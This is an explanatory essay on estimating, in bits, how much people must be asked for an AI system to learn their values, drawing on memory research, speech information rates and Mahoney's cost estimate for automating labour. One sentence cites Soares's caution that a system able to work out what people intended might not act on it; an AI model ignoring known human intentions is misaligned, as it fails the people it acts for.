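# How much must people be asked before an AI system can know what they value?

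## What does it mean to measure human values in bits?

An AI system that acts on people's behalf needs some account of what they care about. Much of that account is already in the writing used to train AI models, which covers a large share of everything people have published and is full of moral argument, advice, complaints and descriptions of what people want from one another. But people never wrote down some of what they value, and some of it differs from person to person. Anyone building such a system therefore has to work out what it must still ask people after training on this writing.

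Information theory, the mathematics of communication, allows a numerical answer to the question of how much people must be asked. It measures information in bits, whether a library holds that information or a questionnaire collects it. The question grew out of an estimate of what it would cost to automate human work. Matt Mahoney, a specialist in text compression, put the figure at $1 quadrillion in 2013. In *The Future of AI*, Mahoney (2025) attributes most of that cost to collecting a billion bits of knowledge from every person as fast as people can speak or type. A person's values may take far fewer bits to collect than their knowledge.

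### Bits, entropy and description length

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the others try to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A good question halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty good questions can single out one object among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A bit is the information gained from one yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely, so finding one object among about a million takes 20 bits. Identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, which is the number of times N must be halved to get down to one. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory, credits the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey.

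Few real questions divide the possibilities so evenly. For the uneven ones Shannon defined entropy, the average information an observer gains on learning which possibility is the true one:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

The sum runs over all the possibilities, and p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The answer to a question has 0.47 bits if nine people in ten would say yes, and 0.08 if ninety-nine in a hundred would. Reading therefore affects how much a system needs to ask, because it learns little from an answer it can already predict. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prefer a practical interpretation of the formula, in which entropy is, to within one bit, the smallest average number of binary digits needed to identify the outcome. For a questioner, each digit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

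Entropy belongs to a spread of possibilities. Description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, belongs to a single object:

K(x) = length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops

A very short program can print a million zeros, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly not much shorter than the list of results. Switching programming languages changes K, the length of the shortest program, by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the object. Entropy and K can differ greatly, as Grünwald and Vitányi show with a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, however long and intricate the messages are. Similarly, if a person lives by one of two published religious codes, both equally likely, one question is enough to learn which, but writing that code out for a machine that had never read it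 could take a whole book.

Any figure for the size of human values depends on what information the machine already has. Conditional description length, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. According to a remark in the online discussion *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, the complexity of values relative to a snapshot of the internet is both much lower and more relevant than their complexity without it. No program can compute K for every object, so entropy is a more practical measure for questions put to people. On average, the two are nearly equal if the probabilities themselves have a short description.

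### What text leaves to ask

A retired nurse knows how to find a vein, the layout of a hospital that has since closed, and several thousand faces. Hardly any of this bears on her values, meaning what she cares about and would endorse as a guide to action. She wants doctors to be frank with her, and she is strongly attached to staying in her own house. Her wish for frankness is easy to guess from published writing, because many patients have described the same wish. But no book records how she would weigh staying in her house against a few more years of life, so an AI system would have to ask her.

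Mahoney's billion bits concern everything she knows. The cost of learning her values depends on a much narrower remainder. Write V for a person's values and T for text. H(V) is the uncertainty about V before any reading, and the conditional entropy H(V|T) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. The difference is the information that V and T share, their mutual information I(V;T). Hence:

H(V|T) = H(V) − I(V;T)

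The quantity on the left is the residual information: what remains uncertain about a person's values after a reader has learned everything that text can teach. It has to come through elicitation, that is, from asking people, interviewing them or having them compare options. The time this takes is

elicitation time = H(V|T) / R

where R is the useful information rate in bits per second. Only bits that concern V, and that T did not already supply, count towards R. A person can talk fast for an hour and add nothing to it.

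The identity holds by definition, so the hard part is estimating its terms. By a theorem known as the data processing inequality, no processing of a text can increase the information that the text shares with something else. So however capable AI models become, reading alone cannot reduce their uncertainty about V below H(V|T).

A text-trained model has learned to predict a very large body of writing but has not yet received feedback on its behaviour. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) treats this training as lossy compression, in which the ideal model keeps only the information that helps it to predict. A model may therefore lose information that was in its reading and have to ask people for it.

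Text also tends to describe populations better than individuals. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), a study of disagreement among people who rate the same material, notes that a model of how ratings spread across a population does not capture which raters disagree or why. Grouping the raters by demographics still leaves disagreement within each group. Even if text established beyond doubt that 60% of people hold some view and 40% reject it, any one person's answer would still have an entropy of 0.97 bits, almost that of a fair coin toss.

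### Five dinners

Suppose a system has to learn how one diner ranks five dinners: soup, pasta, fish, steak and a very hot curry. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible rankings. If all are equally likely, H(V) is log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. In the worst case, the diner must answer at least seven yes-or-no questions, because six answers can distinguish only 64 rankings.

Suppose the system has read text from which it can conclude that this diner ranks soup and pasta above fish and steak, and ranks the curry either first or last. That leaves two orders for soup and pasta, two for fish and steak, and two places for the curry, which makes 8 rankings. If these are equally likely, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The text has supplied 3.9 bits, and the diner must supply the other 3, which takes three questions: soup or pasta, fish or steak, and curry or soup. At five seconds an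 answer, R is 0.2 bits per second and the elicitation takes 15 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for the seven questions the system would need without the text.

The 3.9 bits measure what the system learned from one particular text, while I(V;T) is an average over all the texts it might have met. Grünwald and Vitányi give the formula for a single text, H(V) − H(V|T=t), and note that it can be negative, although the average never is. A negative value means that the text left the reader less certain than before. For example, a system that was nearly sure the diner ate meat might become less sure after reading that the diner had just married a vegetarian.

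The three-bit figure also depends on the eight rankings being equally likely. If one had a probability of one half and the other seven shared the rest equally, the entropy would drop to 2.4 bits, and a good questioner would first ask whether the most likely ranking was correct.

Mistakes increase the number of answers needed. A diner who gives the wrong answer one time in ten conveys at most 0.53 bits per answer, so gaining three bits takes nearly six answers at best. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) gives the general rule that a question's expected information gain is the entropy of the answer, given all earlier answers, minus the entropy the answer would still have if the questioner already knew the person's preferences. For this diner, that is at most 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The paper then adjusts the gain for the chance of getting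 a reply, because even a revealing question yields no information if people decline to answer it.

### Where the evidence comes from

Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people value from evidence, instead of having programmers write the values in by hand. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argues for it by analogy with vision. Nobody can write down a satisfactory rule for recognising a cat in a video, but engineers can train a system to do it using labelled examples. Soares also cautions that a system clever enough to work out what people intended need not act on it. This caution applies to every figure in bits, because residual information measures only what the system has yet to learn.

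Evidence of what people value can come from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers what people want from what they do, assuming they pursue their aims effectively. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that this is too narrow and that systems should also infer some of a person's values from that person's other values, since values have a rational structure. If that is right, one answer can make several further questions unnecessary.

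Preference elicitation is more direct. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes an assistant that asks a user a limited number of questions before helping with a task, and offers graded replies such as a scale from 1 to 5. A reply on that scale carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits.

Developers also train models on human comparisons. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers use many such choices to derive a numerical reward, then train the model further to increase it. Each choice conveys at most one bit. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) observes that the responses themselves are a second signal in the data. If people wrote them, the responses may contain far more than one bit, but they are evidence of how people answer, which can differ from what people prefer.

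A preference is only one person's ranking of particular options, and it is often thin evidence about their values. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) argue in *VISTA* that comparisons collected on one task stay tied to that task, whereas a person's priorities hold across situations. Their system infers a profile of someone's values from survey answers and uses it to predict the person's other answers. One of their tests uses 226 statements from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Of these, 217 have two possible answers and nine have three. Even if the answers were independent and each option equally likely, a complete set would contain about 231 bits, roughly as much as 29 characters of plain text at eight bits each.

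The true figure must be lower, because a person's answers to different questions are related. The joint entropy of several answers equals the sum of their separate entropies only when the answers are independent, and otherwise it is smaller. Xu and colleagues use this by choosing the question expected to reveal the most about the answers they want to predict. Their system could stop after 6% of the questionnaire and keep 94% of the improvement in predicting survey responses that a full set of answers brought. Predicting those responses is still much less than knowing what someone values.

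### Which bits count

These calculations require first deciding what V stands for. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers and found that researchers often use terms for different aims interchangeably. They distinguish six aims: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, desires, interests and values. The choice among them changes what is measured. An observer can infer preferences from behaviour, but these may include preferences for things that harm the person. Inferring desires, meaning what someone would want if rational and informed, requires a correction that observed choices don't supply. Shen and colleagues also stress that values differ between people and change over time, so even a complete set of answers can become outdated.

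A more difficult objection is that bits don't measure importance. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, which was reasonable for telegraphy but is a defect when measuring values. Learning whether someone prefers soup to pasta can provide exactly one bit, and so can learning whether they would want to be kept alive on a ventilator. Soares imagines a system that asks its operators about wind patterns in the first week and differences in elevation in the second, and asks whether the people in a good outcome need brains only after the operators have lost interest. Each of these questions might reduce the system's uncertainty, even though the last matters far more.

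Soares suggests that a system with a good enough model of human beings may already have the data to work out that people care more about brains than about the wind, if its designers can get it to use that data properly. The selection rule in *VISTA* is a more modest fix. It scores a question only by what the answer would reveal about a chosen set of other answers. The designers still have to choose that set, and if they chose poorly, the system would go back to asking about the wind.

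## How much does one person remember?

Mahoney's figure of a billion bits of knowledge per person is the same size as a 1986 estimate of human memory. Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, published the estimate in *How Much Do People Remember?* He estimated functional memory capacity, the amount of learned information that a person can be shown to retain, rather than the amount the brain could hold. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future. An experimenter measures what goes in, waits, and measures what comes out.

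Landauer estimated in three ways that a person remembers about 10⁹ bits. First, he multiplied the rate at which people absorb and retain new material by the length of a life. Second, he corrected that rate for forgetting. Third, he estimated how much information adults must have in memory to perform as they do, for example to know as many words as they do.

### From a test score to a number of bits

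Roger Shepard showed people 612 pictures once each, for about six seconds per picture. He then showed them pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and asked which they had seen. Standing reported in 1973 that they chose correctly 98% of the time. Similar tests gave 90% for single words and 88% for short sentences.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, describe how Landauer converted such scores into bits. He imagined that memory stores each picture as a random string of binary digits, and asked how long the strings would have to be to produce the observed score. Strings of b digits can take 2ᵇ different forms. A new picture will therefore share its string with one of the 612 old pictures with a probability of about 612/2ᵇ. When that happens the viewer cannot tell old from new and has to guess, which gives the wrong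 answer half the time. So:

error rate = ½ × 612 / 2ᵇ

Shepard's viewers had an error rate of 0.02, which makes 2ᵇ equal to 15,300 and b about 13.9 bits per picture. At six seconds a picture, they retained 2.3 bits per second.

Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per item. Mollica and Piantadosi cite two later experiments with results in that range. One gave 13.8 bits, and the other, with children aged four and six, gave 10.4. These figures are minimums because people may remember more than the test can detect. An ideal memory needs no more than 14 bits to tell an old picture from a new one, but a viewer who also remembers that the picture had a dog on the left has retained more than that.

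Tests on written passages need a further correction, because an intelligent person can answer many of the questions without reading the passage. According to Merkle, many of the experiments Landauer analysed therefore compared people who had seen the material with people who had not, and Landauer counted only the difference. Suppose that non-readers get 60% of a set of true-or-false questions right and readers get 80%. The uncertainty about each answer falls from 0.97 bits to 0.72, so reading has supplied 0.25 bits per question. If it would take 400 independent questions to cover the passage, the readers have retained about 100 bits, or 2 bits per second if they read for 50 seconds.

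Landauer applied this kind of analysis to experiments with text, pictures, spoken words, short pieces of music and nonsense syllables, with delays of minutes to days before the test. The result was always close to 2 bits per second. The agreement is impressive because the materials are so different, although Merkle says the lifetime estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

People can take in information much faster than this if they do not have to remember it for long. Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the record for memorising playing cards at about 18 bits per second. The order of a shuffled pack contains 226 bits, but the memoriser has to remember it for only about five minutes.

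### A lifetime at two bits a second

A person who is awake for 16 hours and retains 2 bits every second gains 115,200 bits a day, or 42 million a year. Over 70 years:

2 × 3,600 × 16 × 365 × 70 ≈ 2.9 billion bits

This is about 370 megabytes, before any forgetting beyond what the original tests already captured. To see how much forgetting matters, suppose that a person gains r bits a year and loses a constant fraction λ of everything in memory each year. After t years the amount in memory is

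B(t) = (r/λ) × (1 − e^(−λt))

With a loss of 4% a year, the 2.9 billion bits shrink to 1 billion. A loss of 2% would leave 1.6 billion and a loss of 10% would leave 0.4 billion, so the order of magnitude does not depend much on the exact rate. Real forgetting is less regular. Students, for instance, forget the names they learned on a course sooner than the concepts.

The assumption of constant intake is more doubtful. Volunteers in a memory experiment attend to new material because someone has asked them to. Few people spend 16 hours a day like that, and a commuter on a familiar train may learn almost nothing new in an hour. On the other hand, the tests could detect only what the experimenters thought to ask about, and real experience contains much more than a list of words.

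One of Landauer's estimates starts from what adults know, so it doesn't depend on how much they take in. He used a dictionary study to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and calculated that recording the sound of each word would take 30 to 50 bits. A vocabulary of 40,000 words would therefore take 1.2 to 2 million bits, which is at most 0.2% of a billion. The rest would have to come from everything else an adult knows, including faces, places, facts and routines, which are harder to count than words. If the retired nurse knew 5,000 faces at 14 bits each, for example, they would add about 70,000 bits.

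Hunter criticised the estimate in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), treating it as a claim about what human minds are capable of. Landauer replied in the same volume of the journal with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988), whose title summarises his defence. The distinction is fair, because counting the books in a library doesn't show how many more it could hold. It also limits how the estimate can be used, since a billion bits is neither the most a person could learn nor a measure of how well that person can reason.

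### What it takes to know a language

Researchers have estimated memory for language in more detail than any other part of memory. Mollica and Piantadosi asked how much information a person who knows no English must learn to know what an adult speaker knows about the language. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes, which they compare to what a floppy disk holds.

| Level | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
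|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Word forms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequency | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The estimate for speech sounds assumes that a child starts out not knowing where in the audible range a sound lies and learns to place it within a narrow band. Each consonant takes 15 bits, 5 for each of three acoustic cues, and each vowel also takes 15 bits. Assuming 50 sounds, the total is 750 bits.

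A word form is the sequence of sounds that makes up a word. The number of bits needed to remember one depends on what the learner already knows about how English words sound. If the learner knows only how common each sound is, a word takes 43 bits on average. If the learner also knows how each sound depends on the one before it, the average falls to 33 bits. It falls to 24 bits with the two preceding sounds and to 16 with the preceding three. Mollica and Piantadosi extrapolate this trend to a best guess of 10 bits per word, for 40,000 words and idioms. Landauer's estimate of 30 to 50 bits per word looks high by comparison because a plain phonetic code makes little use of these patterns.

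To estimate how much people remember about word frequency, Mollica and Piantadosi asked 251 people which of two words was more common, and 76.6% of the answers were correct. They suppose that people sort words into M levels of frequency and make a mistake whenever both words fall in the same level, which happens with probability 1/M. Setting 1/M to the error rate of 0.234 gives about four levels, or 2 bits per word. But someone who guesses between two words in the same level should be right half the time. That would make M about 2 and the information 1 bit per word, which is the paper's lower bound.

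Syntax takes surprisingly little information. The calculation uses 111 textbook sentences that share as little structure as possible, and counts the ways of grouping the words in each one. Knowing the grammar means knowing which grouping is correct. An 11-word sentence, for example, has 16,796 possible groupings, and the preprint gives the information needed to identify the correct one as 9.7 bits. But 9.7 is the natural logarithm of 16,796, and the value in bits is 14. If the same error affects the whole calculation, syntax takes about 1,000 bits instead of 697, which is still less than the preprint's estimate for four word meanings.

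Word meanings make up 96% of the total, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how the paper measures them. Mollica and Piantadosi picture meanings as regions in a space with many dimensions. Someone who learns the word "accordion" narrows its meaning from the whole space to a small region, though they may remain unsure whether a concertina counts. The information gained is

(N/2) × log₂(R/r)

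where N is the number of dimensions, R is the spread of the whole space and r is the spread of the one meaning. The authors estimated R and r from distances between 10,000 nouns in WordNet, a database of how words relate to each other, and found 0.5 to 2 bits per dimension. Earlier research put the number of dimensions at between 100 and 500. They chose 1 bit and 300 dimensions, so each word takes 300 bits and 40,000 words take 12 million. *How much information is in a language?*, a commentary on the paper, makes this more concrete by treating a dimension as a yes-or-no feature. "Girl" is then female and not adult, and "bachelor" is adult and not married.

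The result could easily be several times larger or smaller. With 100 dimensions at half a bit each, word meanings would take only 2 million bits. The formula also seems to be missing a factor of two. The paper's calculation for speech sounds uses the standard expression for the entropy of a bell curve, which would make the gain per dimension log₂(R/r) and raise the best guess to 24 million bits. However, the calculation treats the dimensions as independent, and any overlap between them would reduce the total. The lower bound instead assumes that children are born with 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which concept, a problem with 40,000! possible answers. Specifying the right one takes 553,809 bits, or about 14 per word.

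The assumed vocabulary is better supported than the 300 bits per word. Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues estimate in *How Many Words Do We Know?* (2016) that an average American 20-year-old knows 42,000 dictionary words and 4,200 expressions whose meaning does not follow from their parts. The bottom 5% know 27,000 words and the top 5% know 52,000. However, the researchers count a word as known even if a person knows only that it exists, which is much less than knowing enough to place its meaning on 300 dimensions.

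The best guess works out to about 1,900 bits a day over 18 years of learning. This is less than 2% of what Landauer's rate would allow, so the two estimates are compatible. Knowledge of a language is also about 1% of a billion bits. Nearly all of it is shared with other speakers and can be found in dictionaries and ordinary writing, so nobody would need to ask a person for it.

### Counting synapses

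Estimates based on the brain's physical structure are far higher. The largest is John von Neumann's figure of 10²⁰ bits, which, according to Merkle, counts every nerve impulse in the brain over a lifetime. This would measure memory only if the brain recorded every impulse.

Most later estimates count synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. In an early estimate of this kind, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1965) supposed that each cell could connect to any of 10,000 neighbours and formed 100 synapses. There are about 2⁸⁰⁰ ways to choose 100 neighbours out of 10,000, so each cell's connections can store about 800 bits. For the roughly 86 billion nerve cells in a human brain, this comes to about 7 × 10¹³ bits.

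Synapses also vary in size, and a larger synapse has a stronger effect on the next cell. The Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* describes how Tom Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and their colleagues measured synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, and found that they can come in about 26 distinguishable sizes. A synapse with 26 possible sizes can store log₂ 26, or 4.7, bits, while earlier researchers had assumed one or two. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, nearly half a million times Landauer's figure. R&D World reported the finding as a capacity of at least a petabyte, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. At 4.7 bits each, this would take 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses, more than the top of the range Merkle gives.

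In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that an adult brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is a thousandth of a bit per synapse, far less than the 4.7 bits that 26 possible sizes would allow. He starts from language models, which by 2022 contained grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and facts about insects. He guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, mainly stores information of this kind, and that it would compress to about 10 billion bits. If the rest of the cortex is similar, the total is 100 billion. As a check, he calculates that a person would have to permanently store 100 bits every second for 25 years to learn this much. That rate is 50 times Landauer's, and Byrnes thinks it is too high if anything.

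Byrnes suggests several reasons why the brain would need so many synapses for so little information. A synapse takes part in calculations as well as storing information, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses. Each small patch of the visual cortex handles its own part of the scene and probably has to learn separately how to detect an edge, whereas a computer program could store that skill once and use it everywhere. Some synapses may also be innate rather than learned, although he expects this to account for less than a factor of two. Unreliable signalling may be another cause, according to R&D World's report. A signal from one cell sets off the next only 10 to 20% of the time, so the brain may need many synapses to do the work of one dependable connection.

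In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to about a trillion bits after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that these would fill about 3 gigabytes even after compression, which is eight times the lifetime total at 2 bits per second before subtracting what is forgotten. If the reports about Peek are accurate, human memory can exceed Landauer's rate, which describes ordinary people in ordinary experiments. Byrnes also conceded that he had confused useful stored information with capacity. A brain may store a huge number of unlikely guesses about the world in case one turns out to be right, and these would take up room without adding much to what the person knows.

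There is no reason to expect estimates from synapse counts to agree with those from memory tests, because a synapse count gives the number of states the brain could be in, while a memory test gives the number an experimenter can distinguish by what people say and do. Many different arrangements of synapses must produce the same behaviour, since otherwise the death of a few cells would change what a person knew.

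The behavioural estimate suits a question about elicitation better. If two arrangements of synapses would lead someone to give the same answers and make the same choices in every situation, no one could tell them apart by asking questions, and an AI system acting for that person would not need to. The synapse count would matter more to someone planning to copy a brain. But a behavioural estimate covers only the behaviour someone has tested, so Landauer's billion is closer to a minimum than a maximum.

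### What memory tests leave out

In most of the tests behind Landauer's figure, people had to recognise something they had seen or heard, or answer questions about it. Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure how many bits it takes to learn to ride a bicycle. Mollica and Piantadosi leave out what people know about the habits and accents of particular speakers, and about what someone means beyond the literal words. A husband who can tell from his wife's "fine" that she minds very much has learned something about her values that neither estimate includes.

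*Measures of Memory* (Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork, 1988) reviews experiments in which an event changed people's later behaviour although they could neither recall nor recognise it. Recall tests and tests of changed behaviour can therefore measure different aspects of memory, and a low score on one is weak evidence about the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example that comes closer to values. A man cries when he hears a piece of music because he once heard it at a time of great unhappiness, but he doesn't know that this is the reason. Some philosophers deny that his reaction is memory, but it is certainly learned, and it may affect what he wants played at his daughter's wedding. If asked which music upsets him, he might leave this piece out.

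Responses like this may take very few bits to record. Suppose the man knows a thousand tunes and ten of them make him sad. There are about 2⁷⁸ ways to choose ten tunes from a thousand, so 78 bits are enough to identify the ten. A physical skill may take many more bits to record, but most of its detail concerns how to do something, not whether it is worth doing.

Tastes lie in between. People can usually say that they like a dish, but they often cannot say how much salt they like in it until they taste it. The information is in memory in the sense that it reliably guides their choices, and a questioner can get it by offering them two bowls of soup with different amounts of salt. A test that relied on people's descriptions of their tastes would record much less.

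## How fast can people state what they know, and what would collecting it cost?

People can convey what they remember only through actions such as speaking, typing, pointing or choosing between two options. The rate at which these actions convey information, in bits per second, therefore determines the minimum time needed to collect it. Published estimates for speech alone range from 13 to 39 bits per second, partly because speakers talk at different speeds and partly because researchers differ in how they treat words that a listener could have predicted.

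### Bits in a second of speech

The highest figure, about 39 bits per second, comes from a 2019 study of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé, Yoon Mi Oh, Dan Dediu and François Pellegrino. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, an announcement from the French national research organisation CNRS, explains the calculation. A syllable carries 5 bits if it is as hard to guess as one of 32 equally likely syllables, and 8 bits if it is as hard to guess as one of 256. All 17 languages fall between these two values. Multiplying bits per syllable by syllables per second gives about 39 bits per second for every language. At that rate, speakers must produce nearly eight syllables a second in a language with 5 bits per syllable, and about five in a language with 8.

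Mahoney instead estimates the information rate of speech from written English. He assumes people communicate at 150 words a minute, which is 15 characters a second at five letters and a space per word. Shannon had people repeatedly guess the next character of a text, and from their guesses he estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney describes how he simulated this guessing game with models whose entropy he knew, and settled on about 1 bit per character. Speech then carries about 15 bits per second, or between 9 and 20 across Shannon's full range.

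*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, also assumes 1 bit per character and gives 13 bits per second for a narrator who speaks 160 words a minute. That is lower than the rate for Mahoney's speaker, who talks more slowly, because Zheng and Meister count five characters per word and leave out the space.

Speed explains part of the gap between 15 and 39 bits a second. English has roughly 1.5 syllables to a word, so 150 words a minute is fewer than four syllables a second. At 5 to 8 bits a syllable, speech at that rate would carry 19 to 30 bits a second. Predictability explains the rest. According to Zheng and Meister, the figure of 39 includes much of the redundancy of language, as the 2019 study acknowledges. Someone who hears "I take my coffee with milk and no" can easily guess the next word. An AI system that has read a great deal can make the same guess, so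 the lower figure is better for elicitation.

Some of those 15 bits reflect how a person phrases a thought, which a questioner may not care about. Mahoney estimates that if a sentence has 1,000 wordings with the same meaning, the choice among them accounts for log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits. That is a small share of the roughly 90 bits in a 15-word sentence, which takes six seconds to say.

A transcript also leaves out the sound of the voice. In 2009 Mahoney estimated that reasonably good compressed speech takes 8,000 bits per second, and the same speech as compressed text about 20. Most of the other 7,980 bits are of no use to a questioner, but some record a long pause before a "yes", which may be better evidence of what a person wants than the word.

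People convey information more slowly in a language they learned later. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* compares readings of the same texts in English, French and Spanish. Second-language speakers produced fewer syllables per second and used more syllables for the same text, so they conveyed substantially less information per second. A project that interviewed everyone in English would therefore need more hours of interviews.

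### Ten bits a second for everything else

Zheng and Meister extend the comparison to behaviour in general and arrive at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. They told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the typist might produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. This gives about 10 bits, because log₂ 1,000 is about 10. Typists rely on the predictability of English to work at this speed, and they slow down sharply when they copy random characters.

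The survey behind the figure covers a wide range of activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Making the movement that matches a light | about 5 |
| Placing pieces in Tetris, at the highest rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
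| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, in the 17-language study | 39 |

Ten bits per second is a fair summary for Zheng and Meister's purpose, which is to explain why the senses take in about a billion bits per second when behaviour uses so few. A factor of four hardly matters beside a factor of 100 million, but it matters more to someone paying people by the hour to state what they know.

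In the experiments with lights, participants responded to whichever of two to ten lamps lit up, and their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. They therefore conveyed the same amount of information per second however many lamps there were. A questioner gains nothing from longer menus if the choice is as simple as matching a light. But people spend most of their time on a real question reading and thinking about it, so choosing among eight options can convey more information per minute than answering yes or no.

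All these rates depend on which differences in behaviour count. Zheng and Meister count pressing a different key, which changes the text, but not pressing the same key for 92 milliseconds instead of 91, which doesn't. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, calls a rate measured this way "task-relevant information flow", the rate at which a person removes uncertainty about the outcome, given a task and a set of possible actions.

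A person being interviewed has to tell the questioner something new, which is harder than typing. A typist copying a manuscript conveys 10 bits per second of someone else's thoughts. So 10 to 15 bits per second is a ceiling on the useful rate R, and real interviews must fall well below it.

In the game of twenty questions, one player can choose an object much faster than the others can learn what it is. The player choosing picks one out of about a million objects within a few seconds, which Zheng and Meister count as a rate of 10 bits per second or less. The players guessing receive at most 0.2 bits per second if each yes-or-no answer takes five seconds.

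### Replies to the ten-bit figure

Some neuroscientists reject ten bits per second as a description of the whole nervous system. Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had omitted the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them, he said, would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. But Sauerbrei also told the newspaper that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Most of what a questioner would want to know falls into that category, and they would rarely need to ask about unconscious skills such as balance.

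Many people also feel that they have far more in mind than they can express. Zheng and Meister call this feeling the Musk illusion, after Elon Musk, who has described the brain implants made by his company Neuralink as a way to communicate with computers faster than fingers allow. They suggest that people could have any one of about 1,000 thoughts in the next second, and mistake this for having them all at once. They predict that even through an implant, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone can already carry.

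Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that there seems to be a speed limit on conscious thought, and that neural engineering may never get past it. Implants have so far been slower than speech. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* cites one that decodes intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. Experiments with eyes, hands and voices can't prove that a much better implant would face the same limit, but they give no reason to assume a faster rate when estimating costs.

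### Choosing is slower than speaking

Developers who train AI models on human comparisons collect information much more slowly than people talk. Most of the time goes to reading the responses, because selecting one is quick. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for pointing with a mouse. Reading two 500-character responses takes 22 to 36 seconds at the speeds in the table above, and choosing the better one conveys at most one bit. The resulting rate is at most 0.03 to 0.05 bits per second, several hundred times slower than speech.

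The comparison overstates the advantage of speech, however. A developer can select the two responses so that the choice between them depends on something the model doesn't know. In an unguided conversation, most of the 15 bits per second may concern unrelated topics, such as the weather, or repeat what the system could have guessed.

### Mahoney's quadrillion dollars

Mahoney was estimating the cost of having machines do all the work that employers now pay people to do, not the cost of specifying values. He argued for his estimate over many years on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can, and in an essay on the cost of AI.

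In *Issue 28* of the newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark (2017) lists the essay's requirements for replacing all human labour: 10²⁶ operations per second, 10²⁵ bits of memory, 10¹⁹ bits per second of input and output, and 7 bits of knowledge per second from each person. He calls the essay "a virtuoso performance of extrapolation" and "numberwang-ery", after a comedy sketch about a game show with meaningless numbers.

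In *The future of AGI*, a mailing-list discussion from February 2019, Mahoney argues that knowledge should be the expensive part of AGI. He says AGI also needs hardware and software, but Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, applies only to the hardware. By his figures, programmers had written about 10 lines of code a day since 1950, and people could still communicate only about 150 words a minute. The programming figure predates AI coding tools.

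Software would be a small part of the cost, even if programmers wrote only 10 lines a day. Mahoney treats the information in a person's DNA as equivalent to 300 million lines of code. Writing that much code would take 30 million working days, or 120,000 working years. At $100,000 a year, it would cost $12 billion, about 0.001% of $1 quadrillion.

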